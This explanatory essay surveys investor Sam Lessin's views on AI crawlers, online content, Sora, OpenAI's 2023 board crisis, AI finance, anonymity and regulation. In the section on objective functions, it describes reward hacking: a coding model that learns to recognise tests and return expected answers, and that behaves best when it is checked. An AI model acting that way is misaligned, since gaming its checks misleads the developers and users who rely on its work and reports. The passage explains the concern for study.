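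Lessin complained that people who use a website accept long terms of service, while robots face only a few basic rules and a clause against crawling that owners can hardly enforce. Robots.txt also cannot distinguish one use of a page from another. *Licensing site content using a text file* takes up a suggestion by the technologist Dare Obasanjo that owners should be able to let search engines index a page but forbid its use in training an LLM. That would make owners' wishes clearer, but crawlers that ignore the present file could ignore the new one too, so the change would need to be backed by law or technical blocking. Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, objected to giving the file legal force in a July 2025 message to an internet standards mailing list, with the subject line *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*. A binding file would restrain archives and researchers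 as well as AI companies.

Publishers have been using the file anyway. UTS (2024), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, examined the files of 34 large Australian publishers and likened them to "a roll call" of bots that the owners had told to stay away. One reason may be that AI companies send sites few visitors for the pages they take. Slashdot reported in 2025 that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, estimated that OpenAI took about 250 pages for every visitor it sent back, and Anthropic about 6,000. These ratios support Lessin's account of how sites lose out, but they do not measure lost readers, because most pages that a crawler copies for training would not otherwise have had a human visitor at that moment. Cloudflare also sells websites tools for controlling crawlers, which gives Prince a reason to stress the problem.

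The best objection to Lessin's forecast is that much of the open web never depended on advertising. Shops, governments, universities and campaigners publish to inform people, and an AI system that repeats their information helps them do that. In *Welcome, All Web Crawlers* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, invited every bot to take its writing. The danger is greatest for news sites and others that need to earn money from each visit, and Lessin generalizes their problem to everyone when he talks about the internet going away.

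### Three kinds of content value

In another post on The Information's forum, Lessin divides the value of content into three kinds. Chemical value is the pleasure of watching something alone, which he ties to dopamine and serotonin. Social value comes from sharing it, because a joke or programme that two people know gives them an easy way to connect and show who they are. Informational value comes from content that helps people make better decisions, such as education and serious news. Before the internet, television and other media sold all three as one bundle.

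Lessin's other writing indicates that he expects machines to win the contest for chemical value. In *Lessin's five steps and the coming AI apocalypse*, Belshaw reproduces Lessin's history of online entertainment, in which celebrity magazines lost to posts from friends, friends lost to professional personalities such as the Kardashians, and those personalities lost to strangers picked by an algorithm. In the fifth step, "pure-AI content" beats the strangers. Lessin also expects informational value to move from the page to the AI system that summarises it, unless the publisher has something nobody else can supply. He expects social value to be the safest, since it depends on other people caring about the same thing.

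But in 2023 he also saw a business in bots that act as followers and companions. In a post on The Information's forum, he advised anyone who wanted to build the next Twitter to go "all in on AI with bots" while Twitter wasted its effort fighting them. In another, he proposed that new users of a social network choose who should follow them instead of whom to follow, since bots could give everyone an audience on the first day. He later suggested a Tinder for AIs, where people would swipe through profiles to find an AI companion.

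These proposals are awkward for his theory, because if people value an audience of bots, machines can supply social value too. By October 2025 he was giving more importance to real people. In "Memetic Warfare", a Slow Ventures newsletter piece about spreading ideas online, he called bot farms "yesterday's game" and wrote that only real engagement reaches "the circles that matter".

### Sora

OpenAI's Sora app let users make short, realistic videos of themselves doing almost anything and scroll through other people's. Fortune (2025) reported worries at its launch that a flood of "AI slop" would crowd out human creativity. Lessin admired the technology, especially the feature that puts a user's face and voice into a scene, but he found video generation slow and the results dull. In the Slow Ventures newsletter he said the app had "Studio Ghibli syndrome", after the fashion for turning photographs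 into imitation Japanese animation, because everyone wants to try it but few want to stay. He argued that stand-up comedy and memes cost little to make and dominate culture because they mean something, so expensive-looking video solves the wrong problem. The app also reminded him of Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, because so many clips featured OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The review is hard to reconcile with his prediction that pure-AI content would beat everything else, unless Sora was a poor early example. Siegler, a technology writer who had invested early in the video app Vine, thought the sceptics had missed the point. He saw what Lessin would call social value in the app, because many of the clips starred the user's own friends and a lot of them were funny. He thought AI had made it easy for ordinary people to create such things, much as Instagram's filters once made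 them feel like photographers.

Sora's cost was a separate weakness. Newport pointed out in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that a $20 monthly subscription bought up to 50 low-resolution videos, whereas TikTok is free and pays its creators. Both writers, like Lessin, were judging a new app, and Lessin's diagnosis was about what users would do once the novelty wore off.

### The creator fund

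Slow's $65 million creator fund bets on social value by backing people whose followers form a community and might buy products from them. Lessin has little interest in their advertising income because it depends on attention that AI content may draw away and, in his view, adds nothing to a business's sale price. TBPN Digest reports that he doubts even the business of MrBeast, the YouTube star whose company private investors valued at about $5 billion, because the audience is young and has little money.

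The fund first has to solve a legal problem, which is that no company owns a creator's most valuable asset, the audience's loyalty. An investor in a startup owns part of the company that owns the product, but a creator who changes direction can leave investors with nearly worthless shares. Slow therefore invests in the creator directly, takes no board seat, and helps set up companies to sell things to the community. Its return then depends on one person staying popular and willing to work for many years.

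Lessin expects AI to help these creators. In May 2025, according to TBPN Digest, he called OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for sexual content, underpriced at about eight times its earnings. Other investors feared that artificial girlfriends would ruin it. He argued its revenue comes from sending huge numbers of messages to subscribers, work that AI can speed up while a person supervises. But subscribers who are happy to pay for messages written by AI may one day pay for an AI with no creator behind it. That is the most serious risk to the creator fund, and Lessin's Tinder for AIs assumes that people would want such a product.

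## What has he said about OpenAI, AI safety and regulation?

### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. When it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a company that could take money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's duty was to make AGI safe and useful to everyone, even if investors lost money. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he "was not consistently candid" with the directors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity. By Monday Microsoft, a minority investor, had offered both men a new research division, and according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, more than 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman got his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him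 out left the board.

As this happened, Lessin asked in a forum post on The Information what anyone could now do with OpenAI. He called its structure, a for-profit company inside a nonprofit, a "turducken", which is a chicken stuffed inside a duck inside a turkey. He admitted the irony, since he "doesn't believe in governance" for very young companies and refuses to sit on their boards. In his next post, he called the move to Microsoft "smart for everyone". He thought Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had handled it brilliantly and that Altman was wise not to start a new company. He wrote that "spite" startups never work and that no startup had ever succeeded with 200 people on its first day.

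People who had left OpenAI over its direction founded Anthropic, which makes it an awkward case for the rule about spite. "Everyone" also left out the nonprofit, whose research would have moved to a company that answers to shareholders. Early in 2023, again on The Information's forum, Lessin had praised Microsoft's original OpenAI deal as "brilliant" and argued that big platforms would need AI "scape goats", apparently meaning partners who take the blame when a model goes wrong. By that reasoning, even Microsoft stood to lose something, because if it had employed the whole team, it would have had to take the blame itself.

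As the crisis ended, Lessin blamed OpenAI's nonprofit structure for "massive value destruction" that an ordinary company would have avoided. He made the argument in "The Founders Should Have Just Paid Their Taxes", also on The Information. The title implies that the nonprofit was a tax arrangement, but according to Platformer, the founders considered a venture-backed startup and rejected it because they didn't want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

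He welcomed the new board, calling Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, "serious" people who would build a business and not lead a cult. He wanted them to give Altman a proper contract, pay him and move on. Soon afterwards he seemed less comfortable. He compared Altman to Julius Caesar, who left Rome to conquer new territory, won his soldiers' devotion and marched them home to end the republic. He asked whether people should fear a "Consul for Life", though Caesar's actual title was dictator for life. The comparison is apt because of the staff letter. If nearly every employee will leave with the chief executive, directors cannot dismiss him without destroying the company, even if he has a proper contract. Still, Lessin considered TikTok a worse governance disaster, the "Big Bertha" of them, because of China's power over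 it.

The four hosts of *More or Less* also devoted an episode to the crisis. Its notes include a choice between trusting "American business and governance" and trusting "fundamentalism", the question "How dangerous is AI, really?", and a remark that a company that needs a flowchart to explain its structure starts from a bad position. The notes don't show who said what. The line about fundamentalism resembles Lessin's posts about cults, but any of the four could have said it. The hosts were also asked whether they would have voted for or against Altman as board members, but the notes don't give the result.

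### The case for the board's power

Lessin measured the damage in lost value. Platformer argued against this way of thinking, saying that most people will never care how much OpenAI was worth but will care a great deal about what it built and which jobs it destroyed. If a board can dismiss a chief executive only when investors agree, it protects the investors. But OpenAI's founders wanted directors who could slow the work down when safety and profit conflicted.

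Altman's other projects made the need for such a check more concrete. While running a laboratory that was supposed to be cautious, he was seeking billions for an AI chip company that might have sped up the whole field. He was also raising a venture fund and launching Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes. Directors can hardly supervise a chief executive if they suspect he is not telling them everything about such conflicts.

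The board used its power badly, however. It never properly explained the dismissal, and both the chief operating officer and the interim chief executive denied that a dispute over safety had caused it. OpenAI was also losing money and needed new investment to continue, so investors could threaten its survival regardless of its charter. Platformer thought the directors had "overplayed" their hand but were right to worry. In his posts, Lessin treats the failure as proof that the structure was a mistake, but it could equally be a reason to give such a board better directors and its own money.

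OpenAI later moved most of the way towards the company Lessin wanted. In October 2025 its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, so it still has the formal power to replace them. Romero (2025) mentions the change alongside talk of a stock market listing at a valuation of $1 trillion, which would make that power even harder to use.

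### Too big to fail

In November 2025, Lessin argued in *OpenAI is Playing Race To Becoming Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI was on its way to becoming too big to fail. He saw its talk of a government "backstop", or guarantee, as the telling sign. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had raised the idea that week and then said the company was not seeking a backstop. A company is too big to fail when its collapse would hurt so many others that the government would probably rescue it. Lenders charge such a company less because they expect a rescue, so it can borrow more and take larger risks with less to fear.

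Lessin saw the "same dynamics" in AI investment that had led to the financial crisis of 2008. Wall Street and sovereign wealth funds had joined the venture firms, and investments began to look safe because everyone was making them. He described the boom as almost a "national project" to make the economy grow faster by believing that it would, and he thought AI could be useful without delivering growth of 7% a year. He also expected public anger if a handful of technologists grew rich while everyone else paid for a rescue.

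The comparison with 2008 is loose. Banks failed then because they had borrowed short-term against assets nobody could value, and each failure threatened the next bank. A fall in technology shares mostly hurts shareholders. The danger grows when companies borrow to build data centres, or when OpenAI's suppliers depend on orders it can pay for only by raising more money. Lessin does not trace those debts in his short essay.

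Three days before Lessin made this argument, Romero wrote that it was already a recurrent idea and listed the deals with Nvidia, Oracle, AMD, Amazon and others that seemed to support it. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht describes a benefit that doesn't require a bailout. AI companies depend on the government to remove obstacles, and a president is less likely to withdraw that help if doing so might crash the stock market. This seems the more plausible motive, since OpenAI would benefit every day, not only in a disaster.

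### "Answers without understanding"

Lessin's doubts about AI go beyond its price. In his forum post on The Information subtitled "Answers Without Understanding", he wrote that he doesn't "like" LLMs as technology, or what they represent about technology's future. He added that they are useful and that he had built practical things with them. In another post on The Information, he wrote that LLMs are not "any real intelligence" because they take existing writing and play an enormously expensive game of guessing the most probable next word.

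That is a fair description of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a test, so the finished model no longer simply continues a passage in the most likely way. The training method also does not determine what a model can do, and AI systems have since solved mathematical problems whose answers were in no existing text. Lessin's phrase may still hold for the person asking, who can receive a correct answer without learning why it is correct.

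He objects to talk of AGI mostly because he thinks it is dishonest. In an August 2024 interview with the Israeli venture firm Aleph, he said LLMs were "cool" and would make Meta's advertising auctions vastly more efficient, but he called that "different than this AGI bullshit". He again blamed such talk on the large venture funds' need for a new story, though that need doesn't make the claims about AGI false.

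### Objective functions that drift from the world

In a 2023 post on The Information, Lessin argued that digital systems are very good at being consistent with themselves and at hitting "digitally native objective functions", meaning targets that a computer can measure directly, but are hard to keep "in sync with the real world". His clearest example was crypto, which he called an amazing platform for trading crypto, while conceding that in most cases it had failed to affect anything outside. He put social networks and LLMs in the same class. A social network can count the minutes people spend watching, for instance, but can't directly measure whether they were glad they watched.

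Lessin had long been interested in the idea. The Information lists his conversation with Tim O'Reilly, "Runaway Objective Functions & Human Agency", beside his predictions for the cryptocurrency market in 2018, which dates the conversation to about five years before ChatGPT.

AI safety researchers worry about a related problem, although Lessin does not make the connection in these posts. They call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. One cause is a reward that only approximates the real aim. For example, developers might train a coding model by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. If real repairs pass 60% of the time, but programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers pass 95% of the time, training strengthens the cheating, even though it repairs nothing.

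The model may also learn a general habit of working out what its grader wants, and carry that habit into other tasks. One could test this by teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things, then checking whose wishes it follows.

This worry goes further than Lessin's complaint, which is about systems that succeed by their own measure and become irrelevant, as a crypto market can. A model that has learned to score well with its grader may greatly affect the real world, and it will look best where someone is checking. Better data about the world would help with Lessin's problem but might do little for this one.

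### Speech, reach and anonymity

Lessin's most definite proposal about rules is to give up anonymity in online speech. In October 2023 he wrote on The Information that people can have only two of free speech, "frictionless reach" and anonymity. If anyone can say anything to millions of people without giving a name, liars and bullies have nothing to lose. A platform could instead limit the reach of anonymous messages, or keep anonymity and reach but remove what it considers harmful. Lessin tells people to say what they want, to whom they want, "but do it in your voice", and expects their reputations to restrain them.

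He thought this mattered more "as AI comes to mess everything up". One person with an LLM can run thousands of accounts that seem to be different people. In a later newsletter piece, *Prove You’re a Robot*, Lessin advised everyone to "assume all content is fake or machine-made until proven otherwise". He told Aleph that cheap cameras had once let an ordinary person prove what a nobleman or priest denied, because recordings were hard to fake. Now that AI can fake them, he expects people to trust only small circles they know, which saddens him.

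The main objection is that some people need anonymity to speak at all. A dissident, a whistleblower or someone hiding from a violent partner may face far worse than a damaged reputation, and a government can demand the names a platform holds. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech, striking down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. Lessin told Aleph that the power to monitor and control speech centrally is "terrifying in a lot of ways", but his proposal would make monitoring easier. A platform could instead confirm that each account belongs to a different person without recording who they are. That would deal with the bots, but it would give up the public reputation that Lessin relies on.

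Identity is also hard to check. Facebook did it at Harvard in 2004 by requiring a university email address. Lessin, who later ran the company's identity group, told Aleph that doing the same for the whole world is "unbelievably hard" and that the problem had left him "incredibly burned out".

In a 2023 post on The Information, Lessin predicted that platforms would surround each user with a thousand AI personalities that reply to everything, and that this would make extremist speech "safer for everyone". An extremist whose audience consists of bots no longer reaches people and doesn't notice. But constant approval from a thousand bots could also make him more extreme, and he can still act offline.

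### AI law and extinction risk

Lessin has made no known statement on any named AI law. That includes the 2023 US executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and the June 2026 order, which Lawfare described that October as calling for a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release. He has also made no known statement on whether AI could cause human extinction. None of his essay titles in the Slow Ventures newsletter from August 2025 to January 2026 concerns AI law or extinction. He may have discussed these subjects on X or somewhere in more than 160 podcast episodes.

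His investment views don't show where he stands on regulation, because someone who thinks AI startups are bad bets could support or oppose licensing AI models. Other investors have made their positions clear. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned successfully against a California AI safety bill in 2024, as Brice (2024) describes in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

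Lessin told Aleph that AI regulation is "a mess." He did not blame governments, which he thinks cannot learn fast enough to make good rules for technology. He was more worried that powerful people and companies would manipulate the state for their own ends. He also argued that software can either enforce a speed limit of exactly 60 miles an hour, with no exceptions for emergencies, or let an AI system decide each case, and he was "very skeptical" of letting AI decide.

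He expected the first political fight over AI to be about chatbots' opinions. "Everyone's got their knives sharpened," he said in TheWrap's *Why the AI Ethics War Will Make the Content Moderation Fight Seem*, predicting that every lobby would press AI companies over their models' values as it had pressed social networks over posts. A post headed "'AI Ethics' Is The Most Dangerous Part of 2023 AI" makes the same comparison. It is among his forum posts on The Information but appears under the name "Lion Lessin", so it may not be his.

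In early 2023 he concluded from this pressure that platforms with a single voice "cannot possibly survive" and that decentralisation was the only way forward. Social networks had survived, he wrote, because they only carry other people's words, whereas an LLM produces its own. His forecast has been wrong so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such a voice and dominate the market. He later recommended open-source software as a way to protect programs "too powerful to centrally manage". Publishing a powerful model does prevent one company or government from controlling it, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

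In July 2023, he predicted on The Information that copyright liability would fall by default on the people who use LLMs, because companies are good at passing risk to their customers. In the largest settlement since then, the company paid rather than its users. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books it had collected. However, that case concerned how the company got its material, not what users did with the model.

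Lessin supports some state intervention. He has called himself libertarian in many respects, but he wants a strong social safety net because it lets more people take risks. In posts on *The Information* in October 2023, he demanded that the United States ban TikTok and suggested new rules for mass media after *The New York Times* misreported an explosion at a hospital in Gaza. His arguments concerned national security and the danger of false news in wartime, and he has not publicly applied either to AI models.

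Lessin came closest to the reasoning behind concerns about AI extinction risk when discussing Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. He told Aleph that even a 1% chance that Durov had been working for Russia would be "an enormous risk", because one person with modern technology can affect so many others. People who fear an AI catastrophe also argue from a small probability of vast harm. Lessin used the argument to recommend encryption and decentralisation.
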